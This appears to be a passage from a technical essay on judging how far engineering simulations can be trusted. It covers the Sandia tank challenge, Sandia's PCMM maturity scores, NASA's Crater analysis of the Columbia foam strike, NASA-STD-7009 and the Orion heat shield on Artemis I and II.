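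The approach requires a theory that remains valid in the new conditions, which purely empirical models, including many learned ones, lack. Engineers also have to choose a form for εₘ, and Oliver and colleagues say that there are not yet general principles for choosing one. The method can't account for effects that nobody included, so Oliver and colleagues value tests on the complete system, which can reveal them, even though these tests are less useful for calibration.

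### From test rigs to nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers need to predict accidents that they cannot stage in a working reactor, so they test smaller rigs and use scaling analysis to relate them to the plant. Scaling analysis compares systems using dimensionless groups, ratios that have no units. For the bracket, the important ratio is the clamp's share of the deflection divided by the share from bending:

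Π = 3EI / (kL)

This ratio is 0.063 at full length, 0.125 at half length and 0.25 at quarter length. The shortened brackets therefore exaggerate the effect of the clamp, which makes them poor scale models of the original. Reducing every dimension in proportion, including those of the clamp, would keep the ratio the same.

Reactors involve too many processes for a rig to preserve every ratio. Suppose a rig is as tall as a reactor vessel but has a hundredth of its cross-section, and leaks through a hole with a hundredth of the area. It drains in about the same time as the real vessel, but has ten times as much wall for each litre of water. If the real vessel would lose 1% of its heat through the walls while draining, the rig would lose about 10%. Engineers call this difference a distortion. *Scaling up assessment of natural circulation phenomena in integral Small Modular Reactor* notes that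 designers of scaled-down nuclear facilities cannot avoid distortions and should try to limit them.

ASME's *Scaling Methodologies for Nuclear Power Systems Responses* (VVUQ 30.1, 2024) covers how to analyze these distortions. According to ASME, it applies to rigs that represent either one component, such as a steam generator, or the entire system. It compares two methods, hierarchical two-tiered scaling (H2TS) and fractional scaling analysis (FSA). H2TS divides the plant into smaller parts and processes, and compares how quickly each process acts. FSA calculates how much each process changes a quantity, such as pressure, over a given period. *Fractional Scaling Analysis* uses FSA to compare a test facility with a full-size Siemens-KWU reactor when coolant leaks from a small break. It treats the accident in stages because different processes matter at different times.

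Scaling analysis can show where a code that matches a test rig might still be wrong about the plant, for example because the rig loses proportionally more heat. The analysis assumes that engineers have identified all the important processes and that no new one appears at full size. Engineers can partly check this by testing rigs of several sizes, but the largest is usually still smaller than the plant.

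### The Sandia challenge problem

In 2013, Sandia gave several teams the same extrapolation problem. *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Workshop* (Hu, 2014) describes an imaginary company that stores a "Mystery Liquid" in pressurised tanks. One tank has failed a safety inspection, although no tank has ever broken. The teams had to use tests at moderate loads to estimate the probability of failure under extreme loads, and recommend whether to retire the tanks. A tank counted as failed if the predicted stress exceeded the strength of its steel, and the probability of this had to be below one in 1,000.

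The teams received a model that left out the tanks' rounded ends. They had measurements of how far the walls moved, but none of the stress. Hu (2015), in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, lists six results:

| Team | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| A | 0.0075 |
| B | 0.0068, with high uncertainty |
| C | Between 0 and 0.0034 |
| D | 0.0000000000000005, with 99% confidence |
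| E | 0, but with low credibility |
| F | No figure, because the data were too poor |

A's estimate is about 15 trillion times D's. In the poster *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, Hu counts seven responses and reports that the teams were split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision. In *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, Schroeder, Hu and colleagues (2016) found that the teams' approaches differed significantly in every part of the work. Hu regarded all six answers as valid and said there was no "right" one.

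Team C's work shows how much the results depended on assumptions. In *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (2016), Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, including Roy and Oberkampf, deliberately used wide intervals wherever they lacked knowledge. They judged the tanks unsafe because the top of their range, 0.0034, was above the limit of 0.001.

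To estimate the model's error, they compared its predicted stresses with stresses calculated from the measured wall movements, but they had to use the model itself for that calculation. If leaving out the rounded ends distorts the model's relationship between movement and stress, both sets of stresses contain the same mistake, and the comparison may not show it.

The available tests also gave little information about the inputs that mattered most. In Choudhary and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, the stiffness of the steel accounted for about 71% of the variation in the largest wall movement, but none of the variation in the largest stress. Wall thickness accounted for 84% of the variation in stress and only 18% of the variation in movement. A model could therefore predict the movements well and the stresses badly. The strength of the steel was just as uncertain, because the data came from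 ten places on a single tank out of 450, which is not enough to support a probability as small as D's.

### Whether an error bound can be justified without data

The strongest argument for stating a bound is that reliable theory can limit the possible results, and tests of the parts can supply the remaining information. For the half-length bracket, a flexible clamp can only increase the deflection, so the rigid-clamp result of 1.247 mm is a lower limit, apart from the uncertainty in the steel. The original deflection test and the laboratory's measurement of the steel together imply a deflection of 1.403 mm, with a 95% range of about 1.33 to 1.47 mm. Nobody has tested a half-length bracket, but this range is based on much more than a trend in past errors. The range is valid only if the steel and the clamp remain elastic and the clamp grips the shorter bracket in the same way, and the engineer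 can check both conditions.

Engineers also have to make decisions without complete data. Roy and Oberkampf point out that engineers have commonly ignored the model's error in new conditions, or adjusted parameters until the error disappeared in the tested conditions. It is more honest to give even a rough bound on the error in the new conditions.

The objection is that a bound can cover only the errors someone thought to include. A 95% prediction interval contains the result 95% of the time only if the new conditions follow the same pattern as the tested ones, and without data from the new conditions nobody can check whether they do. The Sandia problem shows that caution does not solve this. Choudhary and colleagues set out to avoid questionable assumptions, yet the top of their range was about half the estimates from teams A and B. They did not claim that their total uncertainty was a guaranteed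 bound. The National Academies also noted open questions about the mathematical foundations of such methods.

The objection rules out an unconditional bound, but not one that depends on stated conditions. The bracket's range is justified because its conditions are few, physical and testable. A bound that depends on an error trend continuing into a new regime has much weaker support, however wide it is. Before relying on such a prediction, engineers should look for an experiment that crosses into the new regime, even on a simpler object.

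## Scoring the maturity of the evidence

By now the engineer has some evidence about every part of the bracket analysis, but its quality varies. For example, the mesh study was thorough, but the model still treats the clamp as rigid and no colleague has checked the work. Whoever approves the bracket needs to know where the evidence is weak. Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) summarises the quality of the evidence in one table. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) divides a simulation effort into six elements and scores each from 0 to 3.

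### Six elements and four levels

At level 0, an element rests on someone's judgement alone, which may be enough for an early scoping study. Level 1 suits preliminary design work. Level 2 suits final design, or helping to qualify a product whose failure would be serious. Level 3 is for certifying such a product mainly on the basis of simulation. The main requirements are:

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
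|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Major parts defined, with significant simplification | Major parts and some minor ones well defined | The object as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | Some physics-based models, calibrated to related systems | Physics-based models of all important processes, with significant calibration | Little calibration, and a sound physical basis for any extrapolation |
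| Code verification | Regular software tests and some comparisons with known solutions | Observed order of accuracy for some algorithms | Observed order of accuracy for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | A qualitative idea of the numerical error | Small estimated errors in some outputs, and an independent check of the inputs | Small errors in all important outputs, and independent reruns of the main simulations |
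| Validation | Comparisons with less relevant tests, or with large or unknown measurement errors | Measured accuracy for some key outputs | Measured accuracy for all important outputs, in relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty mixed together | The two kept separate, with sensitivity analysis for most parameters | Comprehensive treatment of both, without significant assumptions |

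Level 2 also requires some peer review, which can be informal or internal, and level 3 requires an independent review. An element must also meet the requirements of all the lower levels to reach a given level. If it meets only some of the next level's requirements, it can get a fractional score such as 1.5.

The people who know an element best should score it, although on some projects the manager knows enough to score all six elements. Oberkampf and colleagues tell scorers to record the actual state of the work, not one that would "look good" in a review.

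The scores for validation and uncertainty can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, because agreement with a test means little if the numerical error is unknown. This rule is fairly lenient, since a team that has never estimated its numerical error can still score 2 for validation.

### Scoring the bracket

Suppose the engineer uses a commercial program whose developer tests it regularly. The scores might be:

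| Element | Evidence so far | Missing for level 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Known dimensions, but an idealised clamp | A realistic clamp, peer review | 1 |
| Physics and materials | Elastic bending, with a measured modulus | A model of the clamp's rotation, peer review | 1 |
| Code verification | Second-order convergence to the textbook formula | Peer review | 1.5 |
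| Solution verification | Three grids, giving a numerical uncertainty of 0.031 mm | An independent check of the inputs, peer review | 1.5 |
| Validation | One deflection test, with a known gauge uncertainty | A separate test of the clamp, peer review | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Scatter in the steel kept separate from doubt about the clamp | A fuller sensitivity analysis, peer review | 1.5 |

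The rigid clamp lowers two scores here, but another assessor could reasonably treat it purely as missing physics and might then give the geometry 1.5.

The company should score the evidence before comparing the results with the scores it needs, so that the target does not influence the assessment. If the bracket holds up a shelf, 1 for every element may be enough. If it supports an aircraft control, the company might require at least 2 for every element, and all six scores would be too low. The easiest improvement would be to have a colleague check the inputs and review the verification work, which would raise both verification scores to 2. Raising the first two scores would require a model of the clamp.

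Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against combining the six scores into one. They compare averaging them to calculating the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. If managers insist on a summary, they should get the minimum, the average and the maximum, which for the bracket are 1, 1.3 and 1.5. In an example with four subsystems, the 24 scores reduce to 0, 1.1 and 2. A decision-maker who sees the zero knows to ask what is wrong, and would not know this from the average alone.

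### Maturity is not accuracy

The scores measure the maturity of the modelling effort, not whether the predictions are accurate or the product meets its requirements. Oberkampf and colleagues stress this distinction, having found that people commonly took a rising score to mean more accurate predictions. They expect accuracy to improve as scores rise in most cases, but say the two do not correspond one to one.

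For example, the deflection test raised the bracket model's validation score from 0 to 1.5. The model still predicted 9.975 mm and was just as wrong as before, but the engineer now knew roughly how wrong it was.

A model can also become more accurate without scoring higher. Adding the measured error of 0.625 mm to the model's output would improve the prediction for this bracket. But level 2 for physics requires modellers to calibrate inputs rather than outputs, so this correction would count against the model. Lowering the steel's modulus to 188 GPa would meet this requirement, even though that value is physically wrong and gives poor predictions for shorter brackets.

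The scores also do not depend on the design limit. The bracket passes with a limit of 12 mm and fails with a limit of 10.8 mm, but its six scores are the same in both cases.

Solution verification is a partial exception, because its higher levels require small numerical errors. Validation has no equivalent requirement, so a team can reach level 3 even when the model's error is large, provided it measures that error carefully.

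### The 2013 revision

Sandia struggled to keep the quality of the evidence separate from the decision it was meant to support. An early version of the table, in Pilch's *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (2006), labelled the columns by how much risk the decision-maker would tolerate. In the 2007 version, Sandia rejected risk tolerance as the basis for the scale, partly because it varies from person to person, but the column headings still linked each level to the consequences of the decision.

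Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, report that as people used the model, an unwritten rule developed that simulations for the nuclear weapons programme should reach level 2. They say this was a mistake, because simulations with lower scores often give decision-makers very useful information.

Assessments also varied widely in rigour. Sometimes one analyst filled in the table quickly, and sometimes a team of analysts, developers and experimentalists met several times to agree on the scores. Even specialists found some of the descriptions vague. A typical complaint was "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me", and many assessments had little effect beyond improving communication within the team.

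The revision changed the table and the procedure:

- **Wording:** "Maturity Level" became "Level", and the headings about consequences disappeared, because people had read the levels as grades.
- **Assessors:** The team now had to include a customer, an analyst, a code developer, an experimentalist and a PCMM specialist.
- **Preconditions:** The team needed a clear statement of the customer's requirements, a phenomena identification and ranking table, and some evidence that the simulation suited the application.
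- **Elements:** The six elements became nine. One of the additions covers how well the team understands the customer's needs. Others cover the quality of the data for calibration and validation. Validation split into two elements, one for the hierarchy of tests and one for individual components, and these and the data elements absorbed the old physics element.

The nine elements contain 39 items, each with its own four levels. One item scores extrapolation, giving 1 to a prediction entirely outside the validation domain, 2 to one partly inside, and 3 to one entirely inside. The team also considered scoring the skill of the person running the simulation, but decided this was "too hot to handle" for now.

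Hills and colleagues recommended freezing the new version for several years because the criteria analysts had to meet kept changing. By 2018, however, Sandia's template for these assessments was back to six elements (Mullins, Beghini and colleagues, *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, 2018).

### Whether the scores are reliable

Scores are comparable between projects only if different assessors would give the same evidence similar scores. The evidence on whether they would is thin and mostly discouraging. Hills and colleagues tried an intermediate version of their revision on four weapons projects, after the PCMM specialists had nine hours of training. On a project about safety in heat-related accidents, they found "relatively large scatter" between team members who had scored the same items, but they do not say how large it was. The team reached a consensus in an ad hoc way. Another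 team, studying a bomb carried beneath an aircraft, said subjective scoring made projects hard to compare. When a team cannot agree, the final version of the tool plots the lowest, middle and highest scores.

It is plausible that models with higher maturity scores make smaller prediction errors, but this has not been established, and the 2013 study offers no evidence for it. Hills and colleagues list as open questions whether any generation of the PCMM helps analysts do better analysis and how to weigh its benefits against its cost. To test whether higher scores go with smaller errors, researchers would need to score many models before a set of blind tests and then compare the scores with the errors. Sandia's tank problem could not provide this comparison because it had no known right answer.

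This strengthens the objection that maturity scores reward process over measured accuracy. A model with a carefully measured error of 30% can get a higher validation score than one that is within 1% of a single, poorly documented test. A manager with a target to meet may also pay for another review when a better clamp model would reduce the error more. For the bracket, knowing that the model underpredicts the deflection by 0.18 to 1.07 mm is much more useful than knowing that its validation score is 1.5. Two of the four teams in the 2013 trial called the method too complicated and too subjective, and one asked how each item connected to credibility.

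Supporters reply that the scores are meant to guide discussion and spending. Mullins and colleagues describe the PCMM as a tool for planning and communication, and say it is not "an absolute number or a score". The trial gives this some support, since the team studying the bomb found a gap in its validation tests and another team realised that it needed more formal checks of its input and output files. These benefits don't require the scores to be precise, or even consistent between projects.

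But according to the same slides, one of the PCMM's main purposes is deciding whether a simulation is ready for uses such as qualification. A decision-maker who uses the scores this way is treating them as grades, whatever their designers intended. For that purpose, the scores need to come with the measured errors and their uncertainties.

### Later schemes

Other organisations have made different choices about what to count and how to summarise it. The car industry's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (prostep ivip, 2025), written by Bosch, ZF and UNITY for an industry association, defines four levels by what the simulation is for:

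1. Trend behaviour
2. Quantitative predictions
3. Design evaluation
4. Virtual product verification and validation

Each level has its own set of credibility factors. Bosch's version of the scheme includes 15 activities in verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. In one example, choosing a preliminary design for an electric motor calls for level 2.

prostep ivip intends the levels as a common language for product managers and simulation engineers. A single level is easier to communicate than six scores, but does not by itself show which part of the evidence is weakest. It also ties the level to the simulation's purpose, whereas the PCMM's designers wanted to assess the evidence first and consider its purpose afterwards.

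The French research institute IRT SystemX uses a questionnaire covering robustness, uncertainty, verification, validation and use. It sets a minimum score for each area, so a high score in one cannot make up for a low score in another. NASA scores each factor on its own list from 0 to 4. The team that modelled a patient on a ventilator reported an average score, which hid how much lower the model scored on the test on real patients than on plausibility.

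### Credible parts and coupled simulations

Manufacturers often build a simulation by connecting models from different teams or suppliers. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the credibility of the component models is not enough to establish the credibility of the whole, which it calls a simulation architecture. Errors that are acceptable in each component can add up to an unacceptable total, and connecting the models can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

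Suppose a motor is mounted on the bracket, and one model predicts the motor's speed while another predicts the bracket's natural frequency. If r is the speed divided by that frequency, and damping is negligible, the vibration from an imbalance in the motor is proportional to:

r² / |1 − r²|

If the true value of r is 0.90, this equals 4.26. If the first model predicts a speed 3% too low and the second a frequency 3% too high, the predicted r is 0.848, which gives 2.55, so the combined simulation underestimates the vibration by 40%. Both models could still have excellent scores, since an error of 3% is small for many purposes.

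Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed the PCMM, NASA's standard, an earlier prostep ivip framework, the IRT SystemX questionnaire and a European regulation on automated vehicles. None has a systematic way to work out the credibility of an assembly from that of its parts, although the PCMM covers how well a model couples different physical processes. They also object that these schemes rely largely on what modellers report about their own work, which is a particular problem when a supplier provides a model without revealing how it works. Independent review at level 3 of the PCMM provides some protection against biased self-assessment.

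An alternative is to measure how much each component affects the final result, and concentrate on the most influential ones. Existing methods only partly do this:

- **Sensitivity analysis** varies individual parameters, but it is unclear how to turn the results into a measure of a whole component's influence.
- **Statistical correlation** between the components' inputs and outputs needs only one simulation run, but the methods reviewed can miss nonlinear relationships. The vibration formula is strongly nonlinear near r = 1.
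- **Ablation**, a technique from research on neural networks, removes parts of a system to see what changes. Engineers cannot simply remove the motor model, because the bracket model needs its output.

Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing a component with a simpler or deliberately degraded version instead of removing it, though there is no established method for this yet. Engineers could also compare the whole assembly with a test of the complete product. Data from such tests are often unavailable, especially early in a design or when companies cannot share their results.

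## Reporting to decision makers: NASA after the Columbia accident

Evidence about a simulation can improve a decision only if it reaches the person who decides. In January 2003, NASA engineers used a model called Crater to estimate how badly a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia during launch. They knew the strike was far outside the range of the model's test data, but this had little effect on the managers running the flight. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

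### The foam strike

About 82 seconds after launch, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Fragile heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a harder material, protected its leading edge. Nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit, so the engineers analysed both the tiles and the panels.

Crater estimates how deeply debris will cut into a tile. Engineers had adapted it from an Apollo-era formula for micrometeoroid damage and mostly used it to assess small pieces of ice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the projectiles in its calibration tests were no larger than 3 cubic inches, or about 50 cubic centimetres. The board's best estimate was that the piece that hit Columbia was 400 times larger, or about 20 litres. At the same speed and density, it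 would carry 400 times as much energy. The engineers had allowed for a piece up to 640 times larger than the test projectiles.

Crater predicted that the foam could have cut all the way through the tiles, exposing the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But a model that overestimates the damage from small debris may not do so for a piece 400 times larger.

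Crater did not cover the leading edge, so the engineers used a method based on tests with ice. It suggested that an impact at more than 15 degrees could break through a panel, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. They judged that the foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice, although some of them were uncomfortable with this extrapolation.

An experiment after the accident showed that this judgement was wrong. On 7 July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76 kg block of foam at a leading-edge panel at 237 metres per second, and it punched a hole about 400 mm square, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The block carried about 21 kilojoules, as much energy as a one-tonne car at 23 km/h. The panel came from the shuttle Atlantis and had flown 27 times, so it was about as worn as Columbia's. The block hit with its flat side, whereas in an earlier test only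 a corner had hit and the panel had merely cracked.

### What reached the managers

In findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board called NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate for assessing debris damage to the shuttle's thermal protection. The reporting was a separate failure, because even with these tools, a better briefing could have made clear that nobody knew whether the wing was intact.

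The engineers did disclose the main problem. The last line of one slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests, but the slide had the reassuring title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The engineers briefed one manager, who summarised their work orally for the Mission Management Team. The board found that the team concentrated on the conclusion that the flight was safe and paid too little attention to the uncertainties behind it.

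The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece. The engineer did not consult the more experienced users at another Boeing site.

Looking at the wing was the obvious way to resolve the uncertainty. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of Columbia in orbit, and the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA never obtained the images. The board also found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, instead of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. Under the reversed rule, a lack of information favours doing nothing, much as a poor gauge can make it easier for the bracket model to pass a validation test.

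Managers had also grown used to foam strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, although the original requirements did not allow the tank to shed any. The part of the tank that shed the foam in 2003 had also shed foam on at least six earlier flights. Over 113 missions, people increasingly treated such strikes as a maintenance issue.

In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated that each mission had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the shuttle to tile failure, and that debris accounted for about 40% of that risk. NASA praised the study two years later, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the agency had not fully used it. The study covered only the tiles, so it would not have revealed the weakness of the wing's leading edge.

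### From the accident to a standard

In 2004, NASA published *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, a report on how the board's findings applied to the rest of the agency. One of the report's actions led to NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations. NASA issued an interim version in December 2006 and the first full version in July 2008, then revised the standard in 2016 and 2024.

The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements. Under most of them, the team must record something, such as the model's assumptions, its limits, or the range of conditions in which it has been validated. The 2024 revision added requirements to track known defects and assess the risk of relying on the results. The standard leaves the choice of methods to other documents, including a handbook that now also covers AI models.

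NASA highly recommends the standard for critical decisions, but it is mandatory only when a programme, project or office adopts it, and for contractors only as far as their contracts specify. A programme can change or drop individual requirements if NASA's designated technical authority agrees.

### Which simulations need the most scrutiny

To decide how strictly to apply the standard, a programme rates the simulation's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision, as in the medical-device procedure. NASA's suggested matrix combines the two ratings:

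| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Simulations in the red cells are clear candidates for meeting every requirement. In the yellow cells, the programme's managers and the technical authority decide together. In the green cells, there is no pressing reason to apply the standard.

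Influence is controlling when the simulation is the only information available, and negligible when there is ample test or flight data from the real system. Consequences are catastrophic if someone could die or be permanently disabled, or the vehicle could be destroyed. The analysis of Columbia's wing would have been rated red, because the crew's lives were at stake and, without images, the managers depended mainly on calculations.

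Programmes can adjust the matrix, so they have some freedom to decide how much scrutiny their own simulations receive.

### Eleven factors, scored separately

Earlier versions of the standard used a single assessment of credibility, but the 2024 version has two. The capability assessment covers how the team developed the model and takes place before the model's release. The results assessment covers a particular use of the model. Crater might have scored reasonably well as a model of damage from small debris, but a separate assessment of its use on Columbia should have exposed the mismatch.

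Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4, where 0 always means insufficient evidence:

| Assessment | Factor | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Data pedigree | Informal records of where some data came from | All data traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate |
| Capability | Verification | Informal checks | Reliable checks of the entire model, with all errors within requirements |
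| Capability | Validation | A sound conceptual model | Agreement with the real system across its full range of operation |
| Capability | Technical review | Favourable informal review by colleagues | Favourable independent review, with the outcomes independently reproduced |
| Capability | Process management | Informal procedures | Measurements and user feedback used to improve the work |
| Results | Use assessment | A suitable type of model, but a first or very different use | Within the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier uses |
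| Results | Input pedigree | Informal records of where some inputs came from | All inputs traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate |
| Results | Uncertainty | Sources identified and described in words | Statistical analysis of the effect of all known sources |
| Results | Robustness | Sensitivities estimated from similar problems | Sensitivities calculated for most inputs and many combinations |
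| Results | Technical review | Favourable informal review by colleagues | Favourable independent review, with the outcomes independently reproduced |
| Results | Process management | Informal procedures | Measurements and user feedback used to improve the work |

The validation factor depends on what the team compared the model with, how much of the operating range the tests covered, and how many outputs agreed:

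| Validation level | Compared with | Range covered | Outputs that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | The complete range of operation | All |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range | All important ones |
| 2 | A representative system | Points within the range | At least some important ones |
| 1 | No measurements required, but the intended use must be clear and the conceptual model must address it correctly | None required | None required |
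| 0 | Insufficient evidence | – | – |

At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed model can replace measurements if it has reached the same level itself. A model must meet the conditions for level 1 before it can reach level 2.

The team has to define in advance what counts as agreement. At a minimum, the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements must overlap. The bracket model would fail this test with the good gauge and pass with the poor one, so if overlap were the only requirement, a worse measurement would make it easier to pass.

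NASA sets no minimum levels. Each programme chooses its own thresholds, and analysts report how far each factor falls short.

### Why NASA does not combine the scores

NASA advises analysts not to combine the scores or compare them across factors, because the factors are largely independent. A good record of where the inputs came from cannot make up for using the model in the wrong conditions. The levels are also only ranks. The step from 1 to 2 may not be the same improvement as the step from 3 to 4, so an average has no clear meaning.

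As with Sandia's scores, an average can hide a serious weakness. If the use of Crater on Columbia had scored 3 for five of the results factors but 1 for the use assessment, the average would still have been 2.7. NASA suggests charting the levels, with one bar or spoke for each factor.

Unlike Sandia, NASA gives no partial credit, so a team must meet all of a level's conditions to reach it.

### What analysts have to report

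Under the standard, a report to decision makers includes an estimate of the uncertainty, the results of both assessments, the findings of any technical reviews, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risks. It also gives the qualifications of the people who developed and ran the model, so it would have disclosed that the Crater analyst was inexperienced.

Analysts must warn explicitly if the model failed any acceptance criteria, if they violated its assumptions or exceeded its limits, or if it has unresolved defects. They must also explain, at least qualitatively, how this could affect the results. If they used the model outside its validation domain, they must state how far outside and what the consequences might be. For Crater, the warning could have read: "The foam is 400 to 640 times larger than the largest test projectile. We do not know whether the model overestimates or underestimates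 the damage at this size."

The uncertainty estimate can be a number or a verbal description. If the analysts have neither, they must say so. This requirement is easy to meet, but it prevents them from presenting a single number as if it were exact.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that analysts report dissenting technical opinions and state whether the results are credible enough for the decision. It requires a record of any technical reviews that take place, but not the reviews themselves. An engineer's unease about extrapolating from ice to foam could therefore go unreported even if the team met every requirement.

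It is difficult to tell how much the standard has improved decisions, because the scores go to decision makers and need not be public, so outsiders have few scores to compare with what later happened. The Orion heat shield shows how NASA has handled a recent failed prediction, although its public statements have focused on tests and analysis rather than scores.

### What the tests missed before Artemis I

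Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon and back in NASA's Artemis programme. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and gradually wears away, carrying heat with it. On the first Artemis mission, an uncrewed flight in 2022, the shield protected the capsule but lost material in ways that NASA had not predicted. NASA's inspector general reported more than 100 places where this had happened and said the problems posed significant risks to the safety of future crews (NASA OIG, 2024).

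Three of the four bolts that attach the capsule to its service module also melted and eroded unexpectedly. SpaceNews reported that NASA analyzed the damage and attributed it to a discrepancy in the thermal model.

Trapped gas damaged the shield. Marín (2026) explains in *Artemisa II* that heating breaks down the resin in Avcoat and releases gas, which has to escape through the charred outer layer. The material was less porous than expected, so pressure built up inside and cracked it. For the Apollo missions and Orion's first test flight in 2014, workers had injected Avcoat by hand into a honeycomb. NASA then switched to separately moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect, so the 2014 flight had tested a different form of the shield.

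The skip entry used on Artemis I also contributed to the failure. In a skip entry, the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. In December 2024, NASA explained that its earlier ground tests had heated Avcoat faster than the flight did. In those tests, a porous layer of char formed quickly and let the gas out. The gentler heating in flight still produced gas, but the char formed more slowly, so the pressure rose. The ground tests were therefore less demanding than the flight for this kind of failure, although they had seemed conservative because they were hotter.

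Engineers later reproduced the damage by more closely matching the heating in flight in an arc jet, a facility that blasts samples with extremely hot gas. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, the more permeable parts of the Artemis I shield did not lose char in the same way. Those parts had flown on the same capsule along the same path, which makes permeability a much more convincing explanation.

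### Flying the same type of shield with a crew

NASA decided to use the existing shield for Artemis II, the first mission with astronauts aboard, and change the path instead. The new path was designed to reduce the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, according to Marín. It also reduced how far Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere, from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left fewer options for avoiding bad weather at the landing site (Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well*, 2026). NASA also planned to add thermal protection in the gaps around the bolts.

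The decision was controversial. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman reviewed the findings with outside experts for half a day in January 2026 and declared "full confidence" in the heat shield (Berger 2026, *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*). The day before re-entry, associate administrator Amit Kshatriya said that the Artemis I flight data, the ground tests and the analysis all supported that confidence (Spaceflight Now, *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*). Neither statement included an estimate of the uncertainty.

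Tests and analysis had also supported the shield before Artemis I, so their support alone was not a strong argument. This time NASA also had an explanation for the damage, had reproduced it on the ground, and had chosen a path that reduced the conditions that caused it. NASA had never flown this shield on the new path, so the decision still relied on extrapolation, but NASA understood the physics better than the Columbia engineers had.

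Orion returned safely on 10 April 2026. NASA's first assessment, published that month, found less char loss than on Artemis I, consistent with the arc jet tests (NASA, 2026). In October, NASA said further analysis had confirmed that the shield performed as expected. Marín reports that the shield had lost material in 9 places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and that the bolts showed none of the earlier erosion. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's independent safety panel, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying".

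This is good evidence that NASA had found the cause, but weaker evidence of how much margin the shield had, because it comes from a single flight. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that engineers are still testing samples and comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much material wore away. Those measurements will allow a stricter test of the thermal models than a count of damaged places.

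The Columbia board had quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the danger of treating a safe return as proof of safety. On shuttle flights before the loss of Challenger in 1986, hot gas had eroded the booster seals, and managers were reassured because those flights had succeeded. Feynman wrote that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a warning. NASA treated the damage on Artemis I as a warning of this kind, and investigated it and changed the reentry path before flying a crew.

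For Artemis III and later missions, NASA plans to use a more permeable form of Avcoat. Hill said it should prevent char loss and restore much of the lost range. But neither Artemis flight tested that material, so the prediction will again depend on ground tests and models until the material flies.

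## How well simulations have predicted in blind tests

NASA has to predict how its new heat shield will behave before anyone has flown it, so nobody can adjust the model to match the result. Blind tests put many teams of modellers in the same position, because the organisers withhold the results until every team has submitted a prediction. Unlike the Sandia tank problem, these tests have a measured answer.

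### Tearing metal parts

In Sandia's Fracture Challenges, teams predict how a ductile metal part (one that stretches before it breaks) will deform and tear. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues explain in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that the parts are fairly simple but unfamiliar, and the teams get limited time and data, as they would at work.

In the first challenge, held in 2012, 13 teams predicted how a crack would run through a steel plate with a slot and several holes. When the plates were tested, they cracked along two different paths. Sandia later found that small errors in the positions of the holes determined which path the crack took. A team could therefore predict the correct path for the plate as drawn but not for most of the plates tested. For the second challenge, in 2014, Sandia gave the 14 teams the measured dimensions of each specimen.

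In the second challenge, a machine pulled a titanium sheet apart by two pins. Seven teams missed the peak force by more than the 10% the organisers allowed. Six of them overestimated it, often because they had not modelled the pins realistically. Treating the clamp as rigid in the bracket model is the same kind of mistake.

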